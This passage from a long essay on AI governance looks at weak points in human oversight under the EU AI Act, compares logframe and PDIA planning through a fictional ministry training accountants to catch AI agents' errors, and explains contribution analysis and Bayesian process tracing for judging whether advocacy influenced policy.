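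There is a fair case for postponing, because without a standard each provider would have had to guess what oversight meant and might have had to rebuild its system a year later. But employers will keep buying recruitment software in the meantime, and managers who stop reading applications in 2026 may be worse at spotting the software's mistakes by the end of 2027. The 2024 Act also exempts many high-risk systems already on the market on the start date, unless their design later changes significantly. If the exemption's cutoff moves with the start date, the delay will permanently increase the number of exempt systems.

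National authorities have had some enforcement powers since August, but Data Protection Report notes that in practice enforcement can begin only once each country has set up its authority. An authority can also exist formally but have little ability to enforce the rules, so the extra time could help if governments use it to hire inspectors who understand the systems.

### The last two links

Even if a standard is good, others will have to carry out many of the steps between decision and practice. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the draft standard on oversight as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A provider could meet it with a clear screen and a working "overrule" button, but a reviewer at a benefits office might still not have enough time to use the button.

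The Omnibus also weakened a related duty in the original Act, which required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. Parliament and the Council said that the stricter version didn't suit every organisation and was a burden on small ones. The requirement for competent reviewers of high-risk systems is tougher, but nobody has to meet it until December 2027.

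In Matland's terms, human oversight is an ambiguous policy that has caused little conflict so far, and hardly anyone opposes it publicly. Results will therefore probably vary a lot between deployers, with a large bank doing something quite different from a small employment agency. Once a standard or a court says how much reviewing is enough, deployers will know what compliance costs, and those that compete on speed may start to object. If inspectors are also weak, oversight could become mostly symbolic.

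Lipsky's account suggests that a reviewer with 100 cases a day and a target to meet will find a shortcut. The quickest is to agree with the AI, and her employer could still truthfully report that a person reviewed every decision.

Some invented numbers show how to combine these losses. Suppose high-risk systems make 1,000 wrong decisions.

| Of the 1,000 wrong decisions | Share of the previous row | Number left |
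|---|---|---|
| The system lets a person see the reasons and overrule it | 90% | 900 |
| The deployer has given someone the authority to do so | 70% | 630 |
| That person has time to read the case | 50% | 315 |
| She notices the mistake and corrects it | 40% | 126 |

Each share is conditional on the row above, so multiplying them gives the share of mistakes that get corrected, which is about 13%. If providers improved every system until the first share reached 100%, reviewers would correct only 14 more mistakes. If every reviewer with authority had enough time, they would correct 126 more.

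The real shares could be very different, and nobody seems to have collected them across Europe. Most of the official effort so far has gone into the standard, which mainly affects the first row. A research team could measure the third row in a few dozen organisations before December 2027 by counting the cases each reviewer handles in a day and timing how long each case stays open on screen. A national authority could then ask for the same two figures in its first inspections. These figures would be harder to fake than a policy document, and most deployers' software already records them.

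## Choosing between a fixed plan and repeated adjustment

A planner who expects a policy to lose much of its effect during implementation can either specify the work in detail and hold everyone to it, or start small and change the plan as results come in. The best-known tool for the first approach is the logframe, a planning table used by aid agencies. Problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA) is a version of the second, in which people define a problem themselves and work on it in short cycles of trying, learning and adjusting.

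Suppose a labour ministry is worried about junior accountants, who used to learn their trade by matching invoices to payments and looking for discrepancies. Accounting firms now give that work to AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) because rival firms do and clients expect lower fees. The agents still make mistakes, but many of the people who know how to catch them will retire within ten years. The ministry wants entry-level workers to keep gaining skills, and has $45 million to spend between January 2027 and December 2029. The ministry and all its figures are fictional.

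### The plan as a logframe

| Level | Plan | Indicator and source | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | The ministry pays firms $3,000 for each junior they send on a 12-week course | 5,000 grants a year (ministry accounts) | Firms still hire juniors |
| Output | Juniors finish the course | 15,000 certificates by December 2029 (course providers) | The course still matches the work |
| Outcome | Juniors find and correct an agent's mistakes without help | 70% pass a practical test six months later (examiners) | Firms give them accounts to practise on |
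| Impact | Fewer serious errors reach clients and the tax authority | Corrections to filed accounts fall by a fifth (tax records) | Firms keep the people they train |

A finance minister could read this in two minutes and know what the money is for. An auditor could check the number of grants, and another country with a similar scheme could compare the cost of each certificate. Gasper (2000), in *Logical Frameworks*, mostly criticizes the tool but presents its defenders' case fairly. They said that it brought objectives scattered through long documents onto a single page, and that its format was clear enough to work as a compulsory routine. They also said that project planning had so much room for improvement that any framework was better than none. At Britain's aid ministry in the 1990s, social planners could even use the column for assumptions to officially question projects that engineers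 and economists had designed.

Gasper mostly criticizes how people fill in the boxes. One problem is "jamming", when planners cram too many steps into a few levels. In the ministry's case, a junior who finishes the course has to get practice, receive feedback and stay in the job before she can reliably catch mistakes, but the table omits these steps between two rows. Another problem is that people usually complete the assumptions last, when they are tired from thinking up indicators. Most of the risk here is in the assumptions. If agents change quickly, "the course still matches the work" could be false within a year.

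He also describes "lock-frame", the habit of never updating the table. Staff at GTZ, the German aid agency, treated finished plans as blueprints, partly because changing one meant admitting an error and asking their superiors for new approvals. A related problem is tunnel vision, in which "look at X" becomes "look only at X". For example, if firms took the grants but cut the teaching they already did at work, the ministry's first three indicators might not show it.

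The fourth indicator, the number of corrections to filed accounts, has a different fault. It could fall because the agents got better, even if the juniors had learned nothing. Gasper cites a similar case in Jamaica, where an American-funded project on workforce planning measured its success by the national unemployment rate, although many stronger forces affect that rate.

A fixed plan can still be right for some tasks. Gasper thinks detailed targets suit work that planners understand and control, so they fit a project to build houses better than one to strengthen communities. Some programmes hardly need to measure their impact. If trials have shown that iodine supplements protect children in one district, the managers of a similar programme in the next district can focus on checking that the supplements reach people.

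His evidence comes largely from agencies' own reviews, published papers and interviews. It shows that people in several agencies misused logframes for decades, but not how much worse their projects did as a result.

### Reform in appearance

The ministry could meet its target of 15,000 certificates without making anyone better at accounting. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2012), in *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, call this isomorphic mimicry, in which governments change what their policies and organisations look like but not what they do. Donors reward the appearance with money and approval, which weakens the pressure to improve. This can leave a government in what they call a capability trap, where it keeps announcing reforms but stays incapable for decades.

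In *Aiming at the Wrong Targets* (2017), the best quantitative work on the problem, Buntaine, Parks and Buch try to explain why development organisations have had so little success in reforming public institutions. They argue that governments dependent on aid need to show their sponsors results, and tend to choose easy targets when they can decide what to promise. One of the three gives examples in Brookings' *Why developing countries get stuck with weak institutions*, such as a "one-stop shop" that makes it simple to register a business but leaves the harder obstacles to running one in place. Governments also set up formally independent courts and then tolerate interference with the judges.

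*Why the “Results Agenda” Produces Few Results* (Buntaine, Buch and Parks, 2014), an earlier version of the study, shows that the evidence comes from the World Bank's environmental projects. The evidence therefore covers one lender in one field, and nobody assigned the targets at random. The finding is a good reason to distrust targets that count new offices, courses or certificates, but it doesn't show that the same governments would have done better with PDIA.

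The incentive probably exists outside aid too. A labour minister who has to answer questions in parliament about AI and jobs needs something to announce, and it is easier to issue certificates than to train competent accountants.

### Two cycles of PDIA

Andrews and colleagues offer PDIA as a way out of the trap. It has four principles. People inside the system choose and define the problem, rather than importing a solution that worked elsewhere. Those in charge let staff experiment instead of insisting that they follow a design exactly. Results come back fast enough to change the next attempt. Many kinds of people take part, so that they will support the reform and can keep it going.

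The ministry's team therefore can't start from "juniors need a course in AI", because that is already a solution. It spends two weeks with twelve firms and keeps asking why juniors miss the agents' mistakes. The juniors say they rarely see one, because senior accountants correct the mistakes themselves. The seniors do this because clients pay a fixed fee, and an hour spent explaining a mistake earns nothing. The team also hears about two other causes, an outdated professional exam and a fall in hiring.

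People using PDIA look for a starting point with authority (someone can permit the work), acceptance (the people affected will go along with it) and ability (the necessary time, money and skill are available).

| Cause | Authority | Acceptance | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors earn nothing for explaining mistakes | The ministry can pay for their time from an existing training fund | Seniors and juniors like the idea | Twelve firms can start next month |
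| The exam tests work that agents now do | The accountants' institute decides | Its members disagree | A new exam takes two years to write |
| Firms hire fewer juniors | Nobody can order them to hire more | Firms would resist | A subsidy would need a new budget |

The team starts with the first row, although the third may well be the larger cause. For six weeks, the ministry pays one senior in each firm for two hours a week. Each senior gives juniors sets of accounts in which an agent made real mistakes, and the juniors try to find the mistakes.

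At the end, the team reviews what it did, what it learned and what got in the way. Suppose juniors found 30% of the mistakes in the first week and 45% in the last. They became good at spotting duplicate payments but still missed four out of five expenses an agent had miscategorized, because they knew nothing about the client's business. Four firms dropped out, complaining that the exercises took too long to prepare.

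For the second cycle, the firms pool their examples, with client names removed, and each junior joins one client call a week. Two of the four firms come back. Juniors now find about half of the misplaced expenses. But three firms tell the team they will hire no juniors next year, whatever the ministry pays for.

The news about hiring matters more than the scores. The team takes it to the finance ministry, which controls payroll taxes and so has some of the authority the labour ministry lacks. Under the logframe, the team might have seen the same fact in late 2028 as a shortfall in grants.

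The scores are weak evidence. Juniors might have improved anyway after another six weeks at work, and the firms that dropped out were probably the busiest. With so few people in each cycle, the team will sometimes change its plan in response to chance differences in scores. It can reduce this risk by making large changes only when two cycles in a row show scores moving in the same direction.

Permission to experiment can be hard to get. PDIA's founders describe a minister who proposed experiments to a group of governors. Some told her that her job was to provide solutions, and others were tired of failed pilots. The work never began. The Accountability Initiative, an Indian research group, expects the same obstacle to limit PDIA in India unless junior officials get more say in policy and better incentives to try things that might fail.

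### How well PDIA works

Most of the evidence for PDIA comes from people who developed or teach it. For example, *Can Outsiders Help Build State Capability?* (2026), a paper from the Harvard programme that promotes the method, bases its advice on the programme's own experience. Such accounts are useful for learning how the method is carried out. But they describe officials who agreed to take part, and teams whose minister lost interest early are less likely to become case studies.

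Matt Andrews made a broader comparison in 2015, using 30 public-sector reforms from a Princeton collection of success stories. More of the evidence fitted PDIA than the rival explanation, in which a strong leader brings in a ready-made solution, but he concluded that both routes can work. Because the sample included only successes, it can't show how often either route fails.

Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) has stronger evidence on the wider question of how much freedom aid agencies should give their field staff. Honig compared the ratings of more than 14,000 projects from nine agencies. In unpredictable settings, agencies that gave their staff more freedom tended to do better. Tight control did comparatively well when outsiders could easily check the work, as with road building. The agencies differed in other ways too, and many of the ratings came from their own evaluation systems.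 Few of these projects would have used PDIA, so the study is better evidence for giving staff room to adjust than for PDIA itself.

A direct test would be hard because people disagree about what PDIA is supposed to improve. In *Development as Capability Building*, Andrews and Samji (2026) acknowledge that there is little agreement about what capability is or how to build it. They define it as "the empowered ability to turn capacity into performance" and list seven building blocks, including motivation and authorization. An evaluator comparing PDIA with a logframe would do better to choose a result that both sides accept in advance, such as the share of an agent's mistakes that juniors catch.

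### Ten doublings in three years

The speed of AI progress seems to favour short cycles. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software.

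The ministry's plan lasts 36 months. If the trend held, the length of tasks agents could complete would double ten times over that period, growing about 1,000-fold (2¹⁰). It would grow tenfold between yearly reviews, but only by about a third between reviews held every six weeks. A course written in early 2027 could easily be teaching juniors in 2029 to catch mistakes that agents no longer make.

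The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. With a 10% error, the plan would span between nine and eleven doublings. The horizons are less certain, and one plausible error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But at the current pace horizons grow that much in little more than four months, so this error matters less for planning than it sounds.

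It is much less clear what the trend means for an accounting firm. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If these ratios stayed constant, real work would trail the chart by about a year and a half, since 33 is roughly five doublings. But Naam finds that they are growing, so the plan would span fewer than ten doublings in the length of tasks agents do at work.

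Doublings also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress is also easier to establish where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, though newer models came closer than those of a year ago. Juniors may need to learn to judge whether a client's explanation is believable for longer than they need to learn to match invoices to payments, because the matching is easier to check.

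Planners can also go wrong by revising forecasts too eagerly. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the plausible range for that estimate was 5 to 66 hours. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours. METR used a newer and harder set of tasks for that figure, so the comparison is rough, but the January guess no longer looks so far off.

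The ministry should therefore base its adjustments mainly on what happens in the firms. Every six weeks, it could ask the same firms which tasks they have handed to agents since the last review. It could use METR's trend to adjust how often it asks.

### When adjusting comes too late

PDIA depends on quick feedback and on being able to undo mistakes, but many structural harms allow neither. Every six weeks, the ministry can count the mistakes that juniors catch, but it won't know until the 2030s whether someone hired in 2027 has become an accountant who can run an office. The quick measure might even mislead the team, because exercises built from known mistakes could make juniors very good at finding last year's errors without improving their judgement about clients.

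Hiring decisions are even harder to reverse. If firms take on no juniors for three years, the profession will have a gap that lasts for decades, and no later cycle can replace the first jobs those people missed.

To roughly estimate how much adjustment will help, a planner can divide the time left before the harm becomes hard to undo by the time it takes to see whether an action worked. If the ministry has three years and can judge the exercises every six weeks, it gets 26 attempts. If it needs five years to see whether juniors are becoming good seniors, it gets no attempts whose results it can see in time, so it has to act on its best forecast, for instance by paying firms to keep hiring a minimum number of juniors.

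The choice also depends on whether people agree on the problem, because a fixed plan written during a disagreement tends to lock in the view of whoever controls the money. One man told Gasper that a donor had herded a group of Jamaicans into a hall to fill in a ready-made table as a condition of funding, and the completed table presumably made it look as if they agreed.

| Situation | Approach |
|---|---|
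| Feedback is quick and mistakes are cheap to undo | Short cycles |
| Feedback is quick but mistakes are costly | Short cycles with a few volunteers, and limits fixed in advance |
| People agree on the problem and already know what works | A fixed plan with a few dated reviews |
| Feedback is slow and the harm is hard to undo | A minimum level of protection now, with short cycles to improve how it works |
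| People disagree about the problem | One or two cycles spent on defining it before anyone sets targets |

This rule is an untested judgement. The fourth row probably fits most structural AI risks, including the ministry's. The ministry needs a fixed rule about hiring and an adjustable way of teaching.

### Fixing the goal and adjusting the work

Combining the two approaches is an old idea. In the 1990s, GTZ considered a "minimum planning framework" that would fix only the strategic goals and a ceiling on spending, and leave most other decisions to the people doing the work. One writer whom Gasper cites proposed "target corridors", or acceptable ranges, in place of exact numbers. Hummelbrunner and Jones (2019), in *Managing in the face of complexity*, mention the World Bank's experiments with results-based financing, in which a lender pays for agreed results and leaves the borrower more freedom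 over how to achieve them. This works only if the agreed results are worth having, because the borrower will deliver whatever the lender pays for, even if that is only certificates.

The labour ministry could keep four things fixed for three years: the goal, the $45 million ceiling, the minimum number of juniors a firm must employ to receive any money, and a yearly practical test run by outside examiners. Each year's test would be based on agents' recent mistakes but keep a few older questions so that the examiners could compare results over time. Everything else could change every six weeks. The finance ministry might release $3 million for the first year and hold back the rest until the exercises, or whatever replaced them, had worked in firms that didn't volunteer.

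Repeated adjustment gives up some of the logframe's advantages. The finance ministry would not know in 2027 what it would be paying for in 2029, and two regions that had adjusted their activities differently would be hard to compare except on the yearly test. The team should at least record each change, the evidence for it and who approved it, so that an auditor can trace the spending.

It should also be clear who may change what. If the team can revise its own goal, it can always report success by changing the goal to match its results. The team should be free to drop an exercise, but only the minister should be able to change the test or the minimum number of juniors, and she should have to tell parliament why.

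Adaptive work can also become a ritual. *Can Outsiders Help Build State Capability?* warns that platforms for teaching these skills may reproduce "the appearance of capability building", particularly when a rigid contract specifies outputs in advance. A ministry could hold a review every six weeks, fill in a page of lessons learned and carry on exactly as before. An auditor can check by asking what the team has stopped doing since the last review. If it still hasn't stopped doing anything after a year, the reviews are probably for show.

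## Testing whether an intervention made a difference

The labour ministry couldn't tell how much its exercises had improved the junior accountants' scores. A randomised trial would have helped. The ministry could have picked half of the willing firms at random, run the exercises only in those, and compared the juniors' scores between the two groups. If the groups were large enough, a clear difference would be hard to explain by anything other than the exercises.

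Randomized comparisons rarely work for whole structural interventions, partly because there are too few units to compare. Suppose researchers sent a report on AI delegation to six of twelve national regulators, chosen at random, and three of those six then adopted a disclosure rule, compared with one of the other six. If the report had no effect and those four regulators would have adopted the rule anyway, random selection would still put at least three of them in the group that got the report 27% of the time. Regulators also talk to one another, so the comparison group would probably read the report too. And the rule might take ten years to change how much firms delegate to AI, by which time a recession, several elections and much better AI would also have affected how much they delegate.

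The effect of a political campaign is even harder to test. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, compared two American campaigns. The campaign for health care reform succeeded in 2010 after decades of work and a prominent failure in the 1990s. The campaign for a law on global warming had a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, a united strategy and support from large businesses, but its bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck. They also noted that opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls worked until everyone did it, so the results of even a fair test of a tactic can go out of date.

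Single links are often easier to test if many people or offices make the same decision separately, as in the experiment with Brazilian mayors. J-PAL's *Testing the Effectiveness of Payments for Ecosystem Services* describes an experiment in Uganda that randomly assigned 60 villages to a scheme that paid landowners to conserve forest and 61 to a comparison group. A benefits agency could randomly vary how many AI decisions its reviewers check in a day and count how many planted mistakes they catch. A regulator that phases in a disclosure rule could choose by lottery which companies start a year early. But a decision that one regulator makes only once needs a different kind of evidence.

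### Contribution analysis

Suppose a research group publishes a report in March recommending that companies disclose how many decisions they delegate to AI. In November, the securities regulator proposes a rule requiring this disclosure, and later adopts it. The group tells its funder that the report worked.

Contribution analysis is a way to test whether an intervention made a difference without using a comparison group. It belongs to theory-based evaluation, in which evaluators test the steps of a theory of change against evidence. John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's auditor general, set out six steps for doing it in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), a brief for people who manage agricultural research.

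1. **Set the question.** The evaluator decides what the report may have caused, how certain the answer needs to be, and whether an effort of this size could plausibly have had such an effect.
2. **Draw the theory of change and its risks.** Here, an official reads the report and recommends the count, her superiors agree, and the commissioners vote for it. She might never read it, or her superiors might think the count too expensive.
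3. **Gather the evidence that already exists.** It should cover the results, the assumptions and anything else that could have produced the rule.
4. **Assemble the story and look for its weak links.** Perhaps the official did read the report, but nobody knows what she told her superiors.
5. **Collect new evidence on those links.** The evaluator might interview the superiors or request their emails.
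6. **Revise the story.** If it is still weak, the evaluator returns to the fourth step.

Mayne considers a claim credible if four conditions hold. First, the theory is reasoned, and at least some of the main people involved accept it. Second, the planned activities took place. Third, the expected chain of results occurred. Fourth, the evaluator has examined other influences and either found that they contributed little or credited them for their share. Most advocacy groups can show from their own files that they meet the first two conditions. The fourth is the easiest to skip because it takes far more work.

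The amount of evidence needed depends on what people already know about the later links. In a vaccination programme, counting the vaccinations may be enough, because earlier programmes have shown that they produce immunity. Nobody has shown that sending reports to regulators reliably produces rules, so the research group needs direct evidence about what the officials did.

The claim also has to allow for several causes at once. According to *Making causal claims* (Mayne, 2012), an intervention makes a difference if it was a necessary part of a package of causes that together were enough to produce the result. Perhaps a company had just collapsed after its AI made a series of bad decisions, and a sympathetic commissioner wanted to respond. If the rule needed the collapse, the commissioner and the report, the report contributed, even though it would have achieved nothing alone.

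*Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) reviews 53 publications on the method. Nielsen and Lemire found that evaluators had refined its techniques a good deal, but they still saw a need for quality standards. They also repeat another scholar's warning that some evaluations claim to use the method without following it. Contribution analysis also takes a lot of work. Two evaluators with five years' experience of the method wrote that they could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions. The research group should therefore spend most of its effort on one link, between what reaches the official and what goes into the draft rule.

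### Weighing each piece of evidence

Mayne's steps don't specify how much a particular email or interview should change anyone's mind. *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) identifies this gap in theory-based evaluation generally. It proposes filling the gap with process tracing, which political scientists use to explain single events, and demonstrates the combination on a campaign for universal health care in Ghana.

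For each piece of evidence, the evaluator asks how likely she would be to find it if the claim were true and if it were false. Her answers determine which of four types of test the evidence provides.

A *straw in the wind* is evidence that is only slightly more likely if the claim is true, so finding it or not finding it changes confidence in the claim only a little. A *hoop test* checks for evidence that should almost certainly exist if the claim is true. Failing the test nearly rules the claim out, but passing it proves little. A *smoking gun* is evidence that would rarely exist unless the claim were true. Finding it strongly supports the claim, while not finding it weakens the claim only somewhat. Passing a *doubly decisive* test strongly supports the claim and failing it nearly rules the claim out, but such tests are rare.

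Say the evaluator starts with a 40% chance that the report mattered, meaning that without it the rule would not have required companies to count delegated decisions. She searches the regulator's files for an internal memo that uses the report to argue for the count. If the report mattered, she thinks there is a 0.3 chance of finding one, since officials settle a lot in conversation. If it didn't, the chance is 0.05, because a keen junior might have written a memo that nobody acted on. Finding the memo raises her belief to

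(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.15 = 0.80.

If she searches properly and finds nothing, it falls to

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.28 / 0.85 = 0.33.

If the regulator lets her see only half of its files, finding nothing should lower her belief only to about 0.37.

The table applies the same formula to one example of each test. All the probabilities are invented, and every row starts from 0.4.

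| Test | Evidence | Chance if the report mattered | Chance if it didn't | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | An official calls the report useful in an interview | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Hoop | Someone on the drafting team had the report before the count entered the draft | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Smoking gun | The internal memo | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
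| Doubly decisive | A log that records the reason for every change to the draft credits the report | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

Advocates usually look for praise from officials, which is the weakest evidence in the table. The hoop test takes little more than an interview and could save the evaluator months of work, because she can largely stop if nobody on the drafting team had the report in time.

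### Rival explanations for the rule

The 0.05 in the calculation depends on what else could have led to the rule, so the evaluator needs a list of other possible causes and the evidence each would leave.

| Explanation | Evidence it predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The report led to the count | The count first appears in drafts after March, with the report's definition of a delegated decision | A draft from February already contains it |
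| The regulator had planned it already | Last year's work plan or budget mentions it | Staff rejected the idea in January |
| A company's collapse prompted it | Commissioners ask staff for options within days of the collapse | Staff had finished the draft before the collapse |
| Pension funds asked for it | The funds' letters ask for a count and define it as the rule does | The letters ask only how often boards meet |
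| The regulator copied another country | The rule uses that country's categories | The other country's rule counts something else |

Some of these explanations can be true together. The collapse might explain why the regulator acted that year, and the report might explain why it chose to count decisions. It helps to ask about the timing and the choice separately, because the research group could have good grounds to claim credit for the choice but none for the timing.

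Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, recommends testing narrow claims. "Organisation X influenced the policy" is too vague to test, so she suggests asking whether a particular paper shaped a particular document, which then informed a particular section of the policy. Her illustration starts with a 0.5 probability of influence. Large amounts of matching text raise it to 0.91, evidence that one organisation had shared confidential drafts with the other raises it to 0.82, and broadly similar content raises it only to 0.66, since organisations often agree without reading one another's work.

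If the three clues were independent, together they would raise the probability to about 0.99. Befani warns that they are not independent, because people who exchange drafts are more likely to end up with similar content. Interview answers can also depend on each other. If each official has a 0.6 probability of saying that the report mattered when it did, and 0.4 when it did not, ten officials who say so independently would raise the probability that it mattered from 0.5 to 0.98. If they had agreed in a meeting what to say, their ten answers would count for about as much as one, and the probability would rise only to about 0.60.

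Matching text can also overstate the report's influence. A regulator that had already decided to require a count might have taken its definition from the report to save time. The report would then have changed the rule's wording, and perhaps improved it, but the regulator would have required the count anyway.

### Gorilla permits in Uganda

A policy decision in Uganda received this kind of analysis. In October 2014, the board of the Uganda Wildlife Authority agreed to double what local communities receive from each permit to visit mountain gorillas, from $5 to $10. The Uganda Poverty and Conservation Learning Group, a network, had been working on such questions. From 2012 to 2015, the Darwin Initiative, a British government fund, supported a £260,652 project to strengthen the network's ability to influence conservation policy.

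This was a single decision by one board, so there was nothing to randomise, unlike with the payments for conserving forest. *Influencing policy change in Uganda*, from the British research institute IIED, describes how an internal IIED team used process tracing with Bayesian updating instead. In IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation*, an interview about the study, Befani explains that evaluators describe several ways the decision could have come about, then look for evidence that favours one of them.

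IIED's summary says the network "appeared to have accelerated and shaped" the decision. This fairly modest claim leaves open that the authority might have raised the payment later without help. It is still hard to establish, because "accelerated" implies a date on which the authority would otherwise have acted. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* acknowledges that the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the intervention's net effect. It therefore can't show how much of the extra $5 for communities resulted from the network's work. The internal team probably had easier access to people and documents, though an outsider might have tried harder to find other explanations.

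### For whom and in what conditions

Even a convincing account of one board's decision is weak evidence of whether a similar report would influence another board. Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley developed realist evaluation in the 1990s to address this problem by examining what works, for whom, in what circumstances and why.

The question also helps with the next link, from the disclosure rule to what companies do. A listed company whose shareholders include worried pension funds might respond to an embarrassing figure by bringing back human review. A privately owned company might publish the same figure and change nothing. A third might learn from its rivals' disclosures that they delegate more, and quickly delegate more too. If these reactions cancelled out, an evaluator who looked only at the industry average would conclude that the rule had no effect, although it had made some companies safer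 and others less safe.

Realist evaluators explain such differences through mechanisms, such as embarrassment or imitation, which operate only in some settings. According to Nielsen and Lemire, Mayne wrote that he had always found discussions of mechanisms confusing. He preferred to list the events and conditions that each link needs. Both approaches have much the same implication for a planner, who should name the kinds of company she expects to react differently before she sees the figures. Otherwise, if she divides the companies in enough ways, she will find some group in which the rule seems to have worked.

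### Evaluations of AI governance work

Published reviews of AI governance work often rely on the accounts of the people doing it. The European AI & Society Fund (2023), which supports civil society groups, summarised reflections its grantees sent in April 2023, shortly before the European Parliament voted on its position on the AI Act. It reports that all of them gained significant capacity from the funding. The reflections are reasonable evidence of what the groups did and whether they found the money useful. But the groups were writing to their funder, and their accounts can't show whether the Act would have been different without them.

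Separating one group's influence on the Act would be very hard. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, describes a coalition of 150 groups that worked on it. Companies and national governments also lobbied, and ChatGPT came out halfway through the negotiations.

The fund's more recent material has a similar limit. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* says that many of its grantees' court victories and advocacy pushes in 2025 took many years of continuous work. That fits what Teles and Schmitt wrote about long delays, though a funder making the case for long grants has reason to emphasise how long the work took. The court victories would be a good place to start a stricter evaluation, because judges publish their reasons. An evaluator can check whether a ruling adopts an argument that a grantee made and the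 other parties did not.

In its 2026 review of its own safety policy, Anthropic credited the policy with encouraging rivals to adopt similar frameworks, which is also a contribution claim. The order of events fits this claim, but the British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in autumn 2023, which could explain some of the same behaviour. Internal OpenAI drafts that predate Anthropic's policy would help settle the matter, but outsiders can't see them.

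### Too many claimants

When a law passes, many groups say they were decisive. Oxfam's *A Healthy influence* states that the charity's $83,000 investment in a campaign before Zambia's 2011 election "has helped bring about a $126m rise" in the country's health budget. That is more than $1,500 for every dollar spent. A small campaign can tip a close decision, so the claim could be true, but such a high ratio is a good reason to ask for strong evidence. The opposition won that election, and the new government might have spent more on health anyway. Oxfam was right to have the campaign evaluated later with process tracing.

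If a rule needed three groups and would have failed if any one had been missing, each can truthfully say that it made the difference. A funder that supported all three and added up their claims would count the same rule three times. Evaluators can also give too little credit. If either of two groups' reports would have been enough to bring about the rule, neither was necessary, and a strict evaluator would credit neither group even though the pair mattered. Evaluators can avoid both mistakes by assessing the groups together first. Ton, Mayne and colleagues have explored ways to rank the importance of different causes, but a ranking doesn't divide credit for the rule into shares.

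Teles and Schmitt want funders to evaluate advocacy organisations over many years instead of judging single campaigns. Funders would look at how well an organisation adapts and whether policymakers take it seriously, and would judge their whole portfolio of grants at once. Teles and Schmitt compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst who pieces together unreliable sources. One advantage of this approach is that a portfolio includes the failures that nobody writes a case study about. But much of an organisation's reputation comes from the same claims of credit, repeated by other people, and Teles and Schmitt admit that peers can be too harsh on competitors and too kind to friends. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* offers a compromise, a list of nine conditions for a successful campaign that is meant to support expert judgement. A funder with fifty grants could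 reasonably follow Teles and Schmitt, but the research group has only one report and one rule, so it still needs to examine the files.

### Keeping the evaluator honest

Befani describes how an evaluator who wants the report to have mattered can reach that conclusion without lying. The evaluator may investigate the research group's contacts with the regulator more thoroughly than those of the pension funds, forget that another organisation published a similar proposal, or accept a friendly official's praise without checking it. Each of these makes the evidence look less likely under rival explanations than it really is.

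The probabilities are also judgements. If the chance of finding the memo when the report didn't matter is 0.15 instead of 0.05, finding it raises belief only to 0.57. Keeping that chance at 0.05 but starting from a belief of 0.2 instead of 0.4 would give 0.60. This is a serious weakness, and two decimal places can make a guess look like a measurement. But evaluators who rely on an overall impression make the same guesses without stating them, so nobody can check them. When the probabilities are written down, a critic can say that 0.05 is too low and point to three similar memos that had no effect. Befani also suggests using ranges. In her example, putting the chance of matching text without influence between 0.05 and 0.15 gives a final belief between 0.77 and 0.91.

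The most useful safeguard is to write down the predictions before anyone opens the files. The evaluator records the exact claim, the rival explanations, the evidence expected under each and the probabilities, then leaves a dated copy with someone outside the team. She should include at least one hoop test that the research group would not want to fail. Someone with a competing claim, such as the pension funds' policy director, could draft the list of rival explanations. Someone who doesn't yet know whether the memo exists should estimate how likely it was to exist.

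The research group can prepare even earlier by keeping a record of who received the report and when. It can also make its influence easier to recognise by proposing a distinctive definition. If the report proposes counting only decisions that no person reviewed within 30 days, and the rule uses the same limit, the evaluator has a much better clue that the report influenced the rule than if both had used a standard definition. But the group should have a good reason for choosing 30 days, because companies may have to apply that limit for years.

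## A worked map: AI in health insurance decisions

American health insurers decide millions of times a year whether to pay for care that a doctor has recommended. For many treatments, the doctor has to get approval first, a step called prior authorization, and the insurer can refuse if it judges the treatment medically unnecessary. Insurers increasingly use software, including some AI, to sort these requests. The case suits a full worked map because the people who decide can be identified by their jobs, and each wrong refusal affects a specific patient on a specific date.

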